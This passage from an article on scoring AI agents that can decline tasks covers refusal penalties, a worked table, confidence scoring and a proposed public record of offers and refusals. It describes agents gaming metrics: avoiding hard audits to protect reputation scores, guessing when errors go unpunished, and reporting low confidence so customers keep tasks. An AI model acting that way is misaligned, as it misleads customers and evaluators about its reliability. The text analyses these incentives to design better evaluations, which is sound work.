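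The proposal could even encourage agents to refuse work. Agents put up a deposit that they can lose for poor performance, but Chishti and colleagues describe no penalty for declining. An agent with a good security card would have reason to avoid the hardest audits. Adding the number of offers and refusals to each card would let customers see how often an agent declines work. AgentReputation is a design without experiments, and Chishti and colleagues leave open how to measure the strength of a check. They rank expert review above automated tests but don't specify whether one expert review should count as much as two tests or 20.

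### How to score a refusal

As with training rewards, counting refusals as failures encourages guessing, and ignoring them encourages cherry-picking. The earlier rule for prudent refusal avoids both by valuing a refusal between a success and a failure. If a success earns 1 point, a failure loses k points and a refusal earns zero, an agent with a chance of success p gains from accepting when

p > k/(1 + k).

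The cutoff is 50% when k is 1 and 75% when k is 3. The next table shows several rules applied to 100 invented tasks whose chances of success are spread evenly from 0% to 100%. We assume that the agent knows each chance and wants the highest score.

| Scoring rule | Tasks accepted | Successes | Failures | Observed success rate | Successes minus failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successes ÷ offered tasks | 100 | 50 | 50 | 50% | 0 |
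| Success +1, failure −1, refusal 0 | 50 | 37.5 | 12.5 | 75% | 25 |
| Success +1, failure −3, refusal 0 | 25 | 21.9 | 3.1 | 87.5% | 18.8 |
| Successes ÷ accepted tasks, with at least five accepted | 5 | 4.9 | 0.1 | 97.5% | 4.8 |

A customer whom a failure harms as much as a success helps gains most from the second rule, although two of the others produce better success rates. If a failure did her three times as much harm, the third rule would suit her best. No single penalty suits every customer, so a record should show successes, failures and refusals separately so that each reader can apply her own weights.

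The knowledge test AA-Omniscience uses two of these rules. Artificial Analysis ranks GPT-6.2 Astra second, behind Claude Fable 5.2, for accuracy, which doesn't penalize wrong guesses. A guess raises the expected net score on the test only if it has more than a 50% chance of being right.

First Proof introduced negative scores in October so that systems would leave a problem blank instead of submitting a wrong proof. But the system built on Kimi K3, a model anyone can download, made major errors in every proof it submitted. A penalty discourages wrong answers only if the system can recognize them and has an incentive to score well.

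An agent could also state its chance of success and leave the decision to the customer. If it reports a probability q, and the outcome is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, an evaluator can score the report as

1 − (outcome − q)².

The agent's expected score is highest when it reports its true estimate. If its true chance of success is 60%, reporting 60% scores 0.76 on average and reporting 90% scores 0.67. The evaluator must learn the outcome of every task or of a random sample. If only delegated tasks count, the agent can avoid a bad score by reporting low confidence so that the customer keeps the task, as in the Confidence Game.

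### What a record should publish

*Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) sets out what AI companies should disclose when they announce proofs. An advisory group of mathematicians at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton issued it after receiving more than 600 replies to a survey. For each result, the group asks for the model's name, the prompts, a summary of the reasoning, the time taken and the estimated cost. It also asks any company that releases many results at once to say how it chose the problems and how many others of comparable difficulty its models tried and failed to solve.

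OpenAI's October release covered part of this list. It gave the number of problems attempted and the average compute used, but it included the prompts and a summary of the model's reasoning for only ten of the results.

An agent that does everyday work needs a similar record that also includes refusals. The table shows what one month of that record might look like for the invented agent.

| Information | Invented agent's entry |
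|---|---|
| Offers | 100 offered, 60 accepted, 40 declined, none abandoned or unfinished |
| Source of refusals | 25 by the operator's rules, 15 by the model |
| Results by type | Easy: 50 offered, 45 accepted, 44 completed. Hard: 50 offered, 15 accepted, 13 completed |
| Definition of success | The finished work passed the customer's own tests |
| Version and dates | One model and one set of rules, 1–30 June |
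| Attempts and cost | One attempt per task, $0.80 on average |
| Human help | None |
| Random check of refusals | 20 attempted, 7 completed |

From this, a customer can calculate the 95% success rate on accepted tasks, the 60% coverage, the bounds of 64–84% and the estimate of 71% for all offers. She can also recalculate the estimate for her own mix of easy and hard tasks if the vendor reports the random checks by task type.

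One month's record will go out of date. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard recommends running the same tasks several times, because an agent that completes a task once often fails it on another run. It also recommends repeating the tests at regular intervals in case performance has declined. A vendor should therefore start a new record with each major version and show the old one beside it, since combining them would hide any change in reliability.

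Most of these entries are counts, so a vendor could publish them without revealing what its customers asked for. The number of offers is the hardest entry to trust, because a vendor can raise its coverage by leaving refused requests out of the log. Customers know what they asked for, so a marketplace or auditor could check the log against a sample of their requests.
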